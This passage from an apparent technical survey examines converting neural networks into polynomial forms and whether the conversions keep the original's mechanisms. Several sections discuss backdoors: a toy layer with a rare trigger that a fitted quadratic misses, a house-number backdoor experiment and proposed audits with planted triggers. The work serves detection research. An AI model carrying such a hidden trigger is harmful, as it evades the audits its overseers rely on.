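wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼᵖ / Σₘ sᵢₘᵖ, where p is even

They took a pretrained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, replaced softmax with this function, using p = 4, and trained it for 100 steps on the Pile, a large text collection. They then ran about 17,000 more steps of range minimisation before making the polynomial substitution. Experiments on the Pile took at most three days on eight A100 graphics cards.

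Across eight benchmarks without examples in the prompt, the converted model's average accuracy was 52.9%, nearly matching the original's 53.9%. It did clearly worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy with five examples in the prompt fell from 56.8% to 48.7%. Zimerman and colleagues have not fully evaluated how well the model generates text. They also report only benchmark scores, not how often the two models agree.

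Attention heads may well work differently after this conversion. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of −4. Softmax puts 99.8% of the weight on the token with the higher score. Raising the scores to the power p = 4 gives 16 and 256, so 94% of the weight goes to the token with the lower score. The quadratic substitute in MPCFormer can also give large weights to very negative scores. Fine-tuning has to change the scores of any head that relied on strongly negative ones, and good benchmark results cannot show whether the head still performs the same function afterwards.

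The result is a polynomial in the cryptographer's sense, but not one that an analyst could read. The division 1/z survives as a long product, known as Goldschmidt's method. For z between 0 and 2, with y = 1 − z,

1/z = (1 + y)(1 + y²)(1 + y⁴)(1 + y⁸)…

Each further factor doubles the degree. PowerSoftmax uses 21 iterations, so a single division becomes a polynomial of degree about four million. A computer can evaluate the polynomial quickly by repeated squaring, but nobody could learn anything from its coefficients.

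*ENSI* (2025), another design for encrypted language models, calls it an open challenge to find a function that can replace softmax without expensive retraining. An alternative is to approximate softmax so precisely that the weights need no retraining. Fan, Chen and colleagues do this with the public weights of Llama 3 8B in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026). They replace the model's RMSNorm, softmax and Swish functions with polynomials and iterative formulas fitted to ranges they measured on sample text. They initially aim for a maximum error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, in each approximated function.

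Wide input ranges again cause much of the difficulty. Fan and colleagues cite a standard bound in which the degree sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to the width of the interval. A few extreme activations therefore raise the degree of the polynomials used for every input. Some of these activations come from the first tokens of a text, which attract a large share of the attention and have unusually large hidden states. Adding a fixed prefix before the user's text can shift this effect onto the prefix. Others come from a few coordinates that are large in many layers. Rotating the hidden states spreads these values over many coordinates, and changing the neighbouring weights to match keeps the network's output the same.

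The measured ranges were fairly accurate for a different collection of text, but not in every layer, so Fan and colleagues add safety margins and checks for out-of-range values. Their system evaluates all 32 layers on an encrypted 128-token prompt in about six minutes.

Of the conversions described here, this one probably stays closest to its original, because it approximates each operation in place and changes the weights only by rotations that cancel out. Since it reproduces the original's nonlinear functions almost exactly, the converted model is about as hard to interpret as Llama 3 itself.

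### Bilinear attention

For an analyst, a more useful replacement for softmax is bilinear attention, which applies the idea of a bilinear layer to attention scores. Each head has two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores for each pair of positions:

wᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

Each attention weight is the product of two scores, with no exponential or division. Each score has degree two in the hidden states, so a weight has degree four, and multiplying by the value vⱼ gives an output of degree five. An analyst can read the two scores as conditions that must both hold, like the AND gate in a bilinear layer. However, the weights can be negative and don't add up to 1, so they are no longer shares of attention.

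Among the 500-million-parameter models mentioned earlier, the version with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than the standard one to reach a loss of 3.0. This comparison is rough, because the second set of queries and keys adds about 10% more parameters and the comparison assumes that both kinds of attention take equally long per step. Allowing for these uncertainties, bilinear attention might be anywhere from 15% less efficient than softmax to 10% more efficient. In smaller models, bilinear attention did much worse, perhaps because the training settings suited softmax models of that size. The models also normalised their queries and keys, so even the bilinear ones were not entirely polynomial.

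Bilinear attention can be faster than softmax attention on long texts. Softmax attention must compute every score before dividing, so the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length. A bilinear score is a product of two dot products, which equals one dot product between longer vectors. The longer query vector holds every product of an entry of q with an entry of q′, and the longer key vector is built the same way. The sum over keys and values can then be computed once and reused for every query, at least when each position can attend to all the others. For heads of width d, the longer vectors have d² entries, so at d = 128 this method takes less arithmetic only when the text is longer than about 16,000 tokens.

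These models had bilinear attention from the start. Nobody appears to have converted a pretrained softmax model to it, and results with PowerSoftmax give some reason to expect that this would be difficult. If a head's two sets of queries and keys are identical, bilinear attention is the numerator of PowerSoftmax with p = 2. Zimerman and colleagues found that p = 2 gave worse perplexity than values between 4 and 8, even with the denominator to normalise the scores. A trained head may need to concentrate on a few tokens more sharply than squaring the scores allows.

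### Removing LayerNorm

Normalisation has proved easier to remove from trained models. Stefan Heimersheim reported doing this in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They make LayerNorm linear by replacing the standard deviation σ in its formula with a fixed number, the average of σ over a batch of text.

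Making this change everywhere at once breaks the model irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues remove one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tune the model before removing the next. They first remove the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, then those before the attention layers, and finally the one before the output. An extra loss term pushes hidden states at different positions towards similar standard deviations, so that one fixed divisor works for all of them. The table compares the resulting models with controls that were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm.

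| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses are for held-out text from OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset. Longer fine-tuning did not shrink the gap, so LayerNorm seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

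On other text, from the Pile, the largest model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original GPT-2 XL. Almost all of the difference came from fewer than one token in a thousand, so the loss on those tokens must have averaged over 100,000. These failures disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out passages with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. LayerNorm rescales a hidden state of any size to a standard size before it reaches the next layer, so removing it allows unfamiliar inputs to produce enormous values. Polynomial approximants fail in the same way outside their fitted range. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour would therefore be working with the kind of input on which such a conversion is least reliable.

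Removing LayerNorm also disabled a known mechanism, the "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons add about the same amount to every output score, which by itself barely changes the probabilities. They make the model less certain by lengthening the hidden state, so that LayerNorm's division shrinks the differences between scores. Replacing the three most important ones with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. An analyst who studied only the converted model would wrongly conclude that these neurons do nothing in the original.

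Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium also reduced the share of heads that gave a text's first token at least 30% of their attention, from 55% to 45%. That token's hidden state normally grows to several times the length of the others, but without LayerNorm it stayed about as long as the rest.

Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect on the output by treating the final normalisation divisor as a constant. This estimate is exact in the models without LayerNorm, but for attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small it was wrong by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect. Attribution graphs also hold the divisors fixed, so this error is a useful indication of how much that shortcut can matter. However, removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a linear estimate of what happens when an analyst copies activations from one prompt to another. Much of the error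 in attribution patching must therefore come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

These results may not carry over to current models, because GPT-2's MLP layers have no gates. Doubling a large input roughly doubles the output of an ungated layer, but it quadruples the output of a bilinear layer and nearly quadruples that of a SwiGLU layer where its gates are open. Without normalisation, a hidden state that is slightly too long could therefore grow much faster in a gated model. Baroni and colleagues suggest testing newer models next, but there appears to be no published test on a gated one.

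Another option is to keep the division and analyse around it. Suppose RMSNorm comes just before a bilinear layer without biases, and x has n entries. RMSNorm divides x by r, where r² = xᵀx/n. Each output of the layer multiplies two inputs, so it contains the divisor twice:

yₖ = xᵀQₖx / r² = n · xᵀQₖx / xᵀx

This ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero, and Qₖ absorbs the trained scale γ. The output is a ratio of two quadratics. Its largest value is n times the largest eigenvalue of Qₖ, reached when x points along the corresponding eigenvector. The eigenvectors are therefore as informative as before, but successive layers no longer combine into one polynomial.

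Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the problem in a two-layer attention-only model by normalising only once, just before the output. This step divides the hidden states of all tokens in the text by the same number, computed from the first token's hidden state. They trained that model from scratch, and it is far from clear that a deep pretrained model could work with so little normalisation.

### How degree grows with depth

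If all of these replacements succeeded, a stack of L bilinear layers would have degree 2ᴸ, which is 4,096 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. With bilinear attention, the degree would grow much faster. Each attention layer multiplies it by five and the MLP layer after it by two, so 12 such blocks give a polynomial of degree 10¹².

Nobody could write out even the stack of 12 bilinear layers as one polynomial. With 768 inputs and an added constant, the full table of coefficients for one output has 769⁴⁰⁹⁶ entries, a number with nearly 12,000 digits. Many entries are duplicates, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, but the number of distinct coefficients still has more than 900 digits. If each layer has 3,072 hidden units, only about 85 million weights define the same polynomial, so any feasible analysis has to work from the weights without expanding it.

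### Working layer by layer

Some properties of the whole polynomial are easy to compute this way. One is the inner product of two networks, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use it to compare networks by their weights, and credit the algorithm to *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.

Take one hidden unit from each network's first layer, with weight vectors u and g in the first network and u′ and g′ in the second. The inner product of their symmetrised tables needs only four dot products:

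½ [(u·u′)(g·g′) + (u·g′)(g·u′)]

Put the results for every pair of units into a matrix E, and multiply by the two networks' output matrices:

G = D E D′ᵀ

Entry (j, k) of G is the inner product between output j of one network's first layer and output k of the other's. The second layer's inputs are these polynomials, and G holds all of their inner products, so the same formula works if uᵀGu′ replaces u·u′ and the other three dot products are replaced in the same way. After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal is the inner product of the two complete networks. For 12 layers, this takes 12 rounds of ordinary matrix multiplication.

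*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* uses the same structure to simplify a single network. Its algorithm ranks the hidden dimensions of a stack of bilinear layers, so an analyst can discard the least important and study the rest.

The shortcut symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising across all the layers together would require the full table. For deep networks, this makes the method sensitive to the order of the steps as well as to the function. For example, one network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring each input in its first layer and multiplying the squares in its second, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then squares the product. The two networks give the same output on every input, but the layer-by-layer inner product between them is zero. This sensitivity may be an advantage when an analyst wants to compare mechanisms, but it means that a low score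 does not prove that two networks behave differently.

### How approximation errors build up

A bilinear network trained from scratch has no approximation error, but a converted one has some in every layer. Suppose each layer adds an error of size ε and multiplies the errors it receives by a factor k. After L layers the total can reach

ε (1 + k + k² + … + kᴸ⁻¹)

For 12 layers, this is 12ε when k = 1 and about 257ε when k = 1.5. Small differences in how strongly layers amplify their inputs therefore matter far more than equally small ones in how well each polynomial fits.

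Polynomial layers tend to amplify errors. The slope of z² is 2z, so an error that makes a value too large also makes the next layer more sensitive. In an extreme case, where a network squares one number 12 times in a row, an input that is 0.1% too large makes the output 60 times too large. Real transformers amplify errors less, because each layer adds to a running total and normalisation removes any error in a hidden state's overall length. Removing normalisation to make the network polynomial also removes its protection against length errors.

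The perplexities from the 2023 pointwise-attention experiment are consistent with this. The final substitution raised perplexity by 4% in the 6-layer model and by 10% in the 12-layer model. Zimerman and colleagues also observed that variances and activations tend to be larger in later layers, which makes those layers harder to approximate. The same group later tried and failed to train 32-layer models with this method.

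For this reason, experiments that replace one layer at a time poorly predict the effect of a full conversion. Even if the errors did not interact, 24 replacements that each raised perplexity by 2% would together raise it by about 61%. Fan and colleagues test for interaction before choosing their polynomials. They add artificial errors to one type of operation at a time, then to all types together, and adjust how much error each type may have. They then measure the model's quality again with the real polynomials, because artificial errors only roughly approximate the real ones. A polynomial makes the same error whenever it receives the same input, so its errors may not average out as random ones do.

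An analyst using Belrose and Rigg's closed-form fit could reduce the problem by converting the layers in order. After each conversion, the analyst would measure the mean and covariance of the activations that now reach the next layer, and use them to fit that layer's polynomial. Each polynomial would then at least suit the inputs it receives. This would take little extra computation, but it appears to be untested.

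### Redwood Research's attempt

Even an exact polynomial may have too many important terms for anyone to understand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem in unpublished work from around 2022. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the work from memory in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Ryan Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this question because it accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, not because it looked easy.

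The method rewrote a model as a sum of terms of different orders. First-order terms give the effect of each earlier word alone, second-order terms the effect of pairs of words, third-order terms the effect of triples, and so on. Greenblatt then read large amounts of web text to work out what the terms did, and tried to simplify some and remove others. The decomposition worked better on custom polynomial language models than on the standard architecture of the time, and he says he got "moderately far" with the custom models.

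He found a long list of small heuristics. Some words counted directly towards "is" or "was", capital letters changed how much attention a word received, and higher-order terms corrected the lower-order ones. He saw no simple way to write down the whole computation, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. The compute needed also rose steeply with each order, and by the fifth it was hard to make the calculations efficient enough to run.

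Greenblatt now doubts that this was the right level for studying a network, though he doesn't think it was clearly worse than the alternatives of the time. He also cautions that larger models may differ in some ways. Redwood published neither data nor code from the project, so nobody else can tell how much of the difficulty came from the models and how much from the method.

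## Testing whether the original's mechanisms survive conversion

Researchers usually judge a conversion by its loss or explained variance. Both are averages, so a conversion can score well and still get a few inputs badly wrong. Neither measures whether the converted network computes its outputs by the same steps as the original.

### A layer with a rare trigger

An artificial layer shows how much an average can hide. It has one output and 101 ReLU units. One hundred of the units are ordinary: unit h computes ReLU(xₕ), with an output weight of +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The remaining unit is a backdoor. It computes ReLU(t − 4), where t measures how strongly a trigger pattern is present, and its output weight is 10:

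y = ±ReLU(x₁) ± … ± ReLU(x₁₀₀) + 10·ReLU(t − 4)

Suppose all the inputs, including t, are independent standard Gaussians on ordinary data. The trigger unit is then on for about one example in 32,000. An attacker who inserts the pattern sets t to 8, which raises the output by 40, nearly seven times the output's standard deviation of 5.8.

The best quadratic for this layer explains 96.7% of the variance, the same as without the backdoor, because the trigger unit contributes only about 0.001% of the variance. But at t = 8 the quadratic's response to the trigger is 0.045, while the original layer's is 40. A larger set of ordinary test data would hardly help reveal this error. The trigger unit activates on about three in 100,000 random inputs, where it adds 2.3 on average, well within the output's normal variation.

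The interaction matrix keeps a faint trace of the trigger. Because the inputs are independent, one eigenvector points exactly along t. Its eigenvalue is 0.0007, about 300 times smaller than those of the ordinary units, so an analyst who keeps only the largest eigenvalues would discard it. In a real layer, where the units' directions overlap, the trigger's direction would also blend into other eigenvectors. The trigger unit is easy to find in the original layer's weights, since it has a bias of −4 and by far the largest output weight.

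Fine-tuning a gated layer into a bilinear one could also remove the model's response to a trigger. Training has to cancel the unwanted contributions of gates that used to be shut, and no example in the training text would favour keeping that response.

Low explained variance does not prove that the conversion lost the original's mechanisms either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active hidden units, the model's predictions were better than with transcoders, even though the layers' outputs had larger errors. Adding more terms to the reconstruction reduced these errors but did not improve the predictions.

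### The right output by other steps

A stand-in can also be right on an input for the wrong reason. In Olah's toy model of this, the original network computes the absolute value of each input. It needs two ReLU units per input, because |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs copies of a single point p, with ones in the first three positions and zeros everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that switches on for p and outputs p:

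p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The transcoder's output at p is correct, but the original has no unit for this combination and handles the three inputs separately. The sparsity penalty explains the difference, because the extra feature lets the transcoder produce the output at p with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point recurred and how strong the penalty was.

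A quadratic fitted by least squares has no sparsity penalty and is less prone to this problem, but can still have it. Suppose three inputs are each uniform between −1 and 1, except that 5% of the data are copies of (1, 1, 1). The best quadratic for |x₁| then has terms in x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, even though the function depends only on x₁. Their coefficients are only −0.016, compared with 0.92 for x₁².

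Comparing the Jacobians of the original and the transcoder, which measure how each output changes with each input, can reveal the substitution. At p, each output of the original depends on one input, but each of the transcoder's first three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians, estimated from how the original and the transcoder respond to small random changes. The memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the three inputs were still slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes that training could satisfy such a penalty in unhelpful ways, for example with features that have large weights but are barely active.

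The same comparison is easy for a quadratic, because its slope at x is 2Qₖx plus the linear coefficients. The closed-form fit already matches the original's average slope over the Gaussian, so the comparison is informative only at individual inputs.

In a real model, nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues saw that with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then keep reinforcing each other. None of this appears in the cross-layer transcoder's graph, which is shorter and easier to read. If the original model also has this feedback, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it, but finding out requires an experiment on the original model.

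### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified version of a model may differ from the original only on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, which it does with attention in its second layer.

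Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in that layer by keeping only their leading directions, computed from 1,000 training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly all strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model also did poorly on brackets nested 11 or 12 deep, where the original succeeded. The researchers suggest that the leading directions carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and that this is enough for familiar strings.

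Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, which requires no data. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training, so an analyst who studied it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings. Conversions that replace softmax run a similar risk because they also change how sharply a head concentrates its attention.

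The results for computer code were more mixed. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no less often on Java functions that were more deeply nested than those in training. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to copy words by finding where they occurred before.

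*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a likely explanation. A direction's variance measures how strongly the network represents a feature, not how much the network relies on it. In an MLP that had learned one easy feature and one hard feature, a simplified model that kept only the two leading directions identified the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the model kept at least four.

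These experiments used small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified attention, not MLP layers. But an analyst who keeps only the leading eigenvectors of an interaction matrix makes a similar simplification. The eigenvalues are computed from weights instead of data, so a direction doesn't get a large eigenvalue just because it varies a lot in a sample. But a direction that matters only on rare inputs can still have a small eigenvalue, as in the trigger example.

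### Several explanations for one behaviour

The usual tests may not single out one explanation, even with a complete list of candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 circuits that were always right. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

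They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching the network for places that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

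Binary inputs account for part of this abundance, because they leave most of a function undetermined. Two different quadratics compute XOR on them:

(x₁ − x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The quadratics (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ both give 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four possible binary inputs. At x₁ = x₂ = ½, the first gives 0 and the second gives ½. Their interaction matrices also differ, since only the first has squared terms. This ambiguity disappears if the inputs can take any value, because only one quadratic agrees with a given quadratic function everywhere.

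For Gaussian inputs with a given mean and covariance, an MLP layer has a unique best quadratic approximant, as long as the inputs vary in every direction. This uniqueness may make the approximant look more trustworthy than it is. The approximant is unique only once the analyst has chosen the degree and the input distribution, and a different covariance can give different interactions.

### Tensor similarity

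If two networks are both polynomials, an analyst can compare them without choosing test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a measure for this called tensor similarity. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, and here it holds a network's polynomial coefficients. The similarity is a cosine:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), where ‖A‖² = ⟨A, A⟩

For two bilinear layers without biases, with interaction matrices Qₖ and Rₖ, the inner product is

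⟨A, B⟩ = Σₖ [2 tr(QₖRₖ) + tr(Qₖ) tr(Rₖ)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Changes to the weights that leave the interaction matrices the same therefore have no effect on the score. An analyst can reorder the hidden units, exchange the two input matrices, double u while halving g, or split one unit into several. For single layers, the score is 1 exactly when one layer's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's.

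The inner product also equals the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over standard Gaussian inputs. Each term in the product of xᵀQx and xᵀRx contains four inputs, and Isserlis' theorem gives the average of four Gaussian variables as a sum over the three ways to pair them. Pairing the two inputs from Q with each other, and the two from R with each other, gives tr(Q) tr(R). Each of the other two pairings joins an input from Q to one from R and gives tr(QR), so the average is tr(Q) tr(R) + 2 tr(QR).

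The two XOR quadratics have a tensor similarity of only 0.47, even though they agree on all four binary inputs.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that such a measure should not depend on a dataset, because a dataset may lack the inputs that trigger a backdoor. In their backdoor experiment with house numbers, tensor similarity separated the models before and after the attack by 0.24, while cosine similarity between the weight matrices, which ignores the symmetries, separated them by only 0.15.

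They also used the measure to find which output a change affects. They trained a model on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data so that the model would forget it, and finally put 9 back. Removing 9 greatly reduced the similarity for the digit-9 output but hardly affected the others. They then took a second model with a different random start and calculated how its coefficients changed when it learned the 9, subtracting the earlier values from the later ones. Comparing the first model with this difference gave the same pattern of forgetting and recovery. An analyst might use such a difference to look in one network for a change first seen in another.

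Tensor similarity doesn't need a dataset, but it assumes that every input direction is equally likely. A difference in a direction that real activations never take therefore lowers the score as much as a difference in a direction they take constantly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better evidence that the measure can detect changes than that it can trace them to particular components.

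The measure's main limitation for conversion is that both networks have to be polynomials, so an analyst can compare two conversions of the same model but not a conversion with its ReLU or SwiGLU original. Extending the measure to the original by sampling would add little for a closed-form fit, because the result follows from the explained variance. If p is the best fit to f under the same Gaussian and the outputs have mean zero, their cosine is the square root of the explained variance. For the layer with the trigger, the cosine is 0.983, with or without the backdoor.

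Comparing converted networks with each other can't reveal a mechanism that conversion removed from all of them. For example, the quadratic approximants of the trigger layer and of a copy without the backdoor have a tensor similarity that differs from 1 by less than 2 × 10⁻⁸. The backdoor in the house-number experiment was easier to detect because the network was already bilinear when it learned the attack, so the weights that encoded the backdoor were already polynomial coefficients.

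### The same intervention in both networks

Testing a mechanism in the original network requires changing something inside that network. If v is a unit eigenvector of the interaction matrix with eigenvalue λ, removing the part of the layer's input x that lies along v should reduce the quadratic part of the output by exactly λ(v·x)². The analyst can make the same change to the original layer's input and check whether its output falls by that amount, after allowing for any linear part.

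A polynomial with high explained variance can still mispredict the effect of an intervention. The closed-form quadratic for max(x₁, x₂) explains 96.7% of the variance, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue measures the difference between the two inputs. Removing this direction replaces both inputs with their average. The true maximum then falls by |x₁ − x₂|/2, or 0.56 on average, while the quadratic falls by 0.14(x₁ − x₂)², or 0.28 on average. The quadratic underestimates the effect by half because the intervention always moves the input to a point where x₁ = x₂, where the quadratic is too high by 0.28.

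A gentler intervention replaces the input's component along v with that of another random input. The resulting changes in the two outputs have a correlation of 0.94. The same approximant can therefore look poor or good depending on the intervention, so an analyst should choose the intervention before seeing the results.

Causal scrubbing, a demanding test of circuits, also replaces values with others from real data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states one of its requirements, that if an analyst calls a component irrelevant, the explanation must still hold when that component takes any value observed on pretraining data. The paper's circuits, which come from models trained with mostly zero weights, do not meet this requirement, and the paper replaces components with their averages instead. An analyst who discards all but ten eigenvectors is likewise claiming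 that every discarded direction is irrelevant. Giving the original layer random values along those directions would test that claim.

Some tests don't require matching internal parts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can help explain a closed one, distinguishes agreement in predictions, in the importance of each part of the input, and in internal mechanisms. To measure importance, an experimenter leaves out one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. This test needs only the output probabilities, so it would work for any conversion, including a student trained from random weights.

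An analyst can also build hybrids of the two networks, as *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does. It adds sparse transcoders to a base model to make it imitate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model fine-tuned for reasoning. The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time, and even the sparsest transcoders reduced this to 13.6%. The researchers then replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with adapted ones. When they trained the transcoders without one term of the loss, the error in the hidden states stayed low, but the hybrids' predictions differed substantially more from the reasoning model's.

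Nobody appears to have tested hybrids of original and converted layers on the bilinear TinyLlama, though they would suit it well because each of its layers has a direct counterpart in the original. If the converted layer 10 now does some of the computation that layer 9 did in the original, a hybrid that combines it with the original layer 9 should perform noticeably worse.

### Tests run so far

Three other kinds of test provide evidence about the original network, at least indirectly. An analyst can try inputs unlike the data used for the conversion, plant a mechanism whose correct description is known, or convert the same network several times and compare the results. The table shows the published tests of each kind as of December 2026. A dash means there appear to be none.

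| Route | Same intervention in both networks | Unfamiliar inputs | Known answer | Repeated conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial activation functions | – | Digits from a second collection and altered photographs | Formula recovered by NN2Poly | – |
| Closed-form fit | Directions removed from MNIST images | Only the images altered for that test | – | – |
| Gated layer made bilinear | – | – | – | Two schedules with equal loss, weights not compared |
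| Distillation into a polynomial | Only with students that are not polynomial | – | – | – |
| Transcoders | Features switched off or changed | Individual prompts | Toy models | Features compared across random starts |
| Removing LayerNorm | Confidence neurons averaged out | Text from the Pile | – | – |

Some of the intervention tests are more demanding than others. Belrose and Rigg changed only the input to a network with a single MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside a language model and followed the effects through many layers, over which agreement steadily declined. The published evidence for the bilinear TinyLlama so far covers only loss.

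The analyst can also find unfamiliar inputs without another dataset, by searching for ones on which the original and converted networks disagree. A search that follows the slope of the disagreement could easily miss a rare trigger, because a ReLU unit that is off has zero slope. It is better to start from the weights. For each hidden unit, the analyst can push the layer's input along the unit's weight vector until the unit turns on, then compare the original layer's output with the polynomial's. In the trigger example, the original layer outputs 40 on such an input, while the quadratic outputs almost zero. This search can raise false alarms, because there may be no real prompt that produces the input it finds. It also appears to be untested.

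Planted mechanisms give the clearest results because the analyst knows what the conversion should contain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, for example, uses a toy model that computes a Boolean function by known steps. A realistic test for polynomials would be to plant a backdoor in a network with ReLU or SwiGLU layers, convert the network using only clean data, and give the result to someone who doesn't know the trigger. The test should also include a clean network, to show how often that person finds a backdoor where there is none. Whether the backdoor survives conversion may well depend on how the network implements it. A quadratic could keep much of a backdoor that uses many units also active on ordinary inputs, but it will almost certainly lose one that relies on a single rarely active unit.

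Converting the same network several times shows which findings depend on the analyst's choices. The closed-form fit always gives the same answer for the same mean and covariance, so the analyst would vary the text used to estimate them. For fine-tuning, the analyst would change the data order or the schedule for β, then compare the resulting layers with tensor similarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) similarly treats a circuit as a statistical estimate and studies how it varies with resampled data, reworded prompts and the choice of method. If a finding changes from one conversion to the next, the original network can't have determined it, but a finding that stays the same may still be wrong because all the conversions may have the same error.

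### Hypotheses and guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much these difficulties matter, partly because they want different things from a conversion. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to generate hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. They found that a feature's influence in the graph, including indirect routes, predicted the effect of switching it off better than simpler measures such as its activation or its direct connection to the output. If an analyst checks every finding on the original model, an unfaithful replacement will waste time but should rarely lead to a false conclusion.

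*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that checking reduces the problem without removing it, because the experimenter measures the effect in the original but still changes features that belong to the transcoder. The paper compares a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse, whose results may not carry over to another species. The objection is weaker for a polynomial fitted to one layer, because an eigenvector is a direction in the original's own activations. Even so, that direction comes from analyzing the approximant, and it may not function as a unit in the original.

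Another weakness of checking hypotheses is that it can only catch errors in those drawn from the stand-in. An analyst studying the quadratic approximant of the trigger layer would never hypothesize a backdoor, and so would have no reason to test for one.

Some researchers would accept an explanation that predicts well without matching the mechanism, which Méloux and colleagues discuss as one reasonable response to their results. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides some support for this view. In its synthetic tasks, separately trained models learned different systematic rules for unfamiliar inputs. Simple patterns in a model's attention on familiar inputs indicated which rule it had learned, even when the model did not use that attention directly to apply the rule. A polynomial approximant might likewise give useful clues about a network's behavior, but an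 analyst would need many comparable networks to learn which clues are reliable.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that usefulness is not an easy substitute for faithfulness. Success on a test task is informative about other situations only if the method has found structure that also matters there. The paper cites classifiers that were built on sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. The objection is serious for audits, where the inputs of most interest are often untested.

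Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want exact comparisons based on weights, so that a claim such as the absence of a backdoor can apply to all inputs. They argue that current architectures don't appear to make this practical, and therefore favour building models with polynomial layers from the start. Exact weights do support some guarantees. For example, the output of a single bilinear layer can never exceed the largest eigenvalue of its interaction matrix times the squared length of the input. Guarantees for a deep network are much harder to obtain, even when every layer is polynomial.

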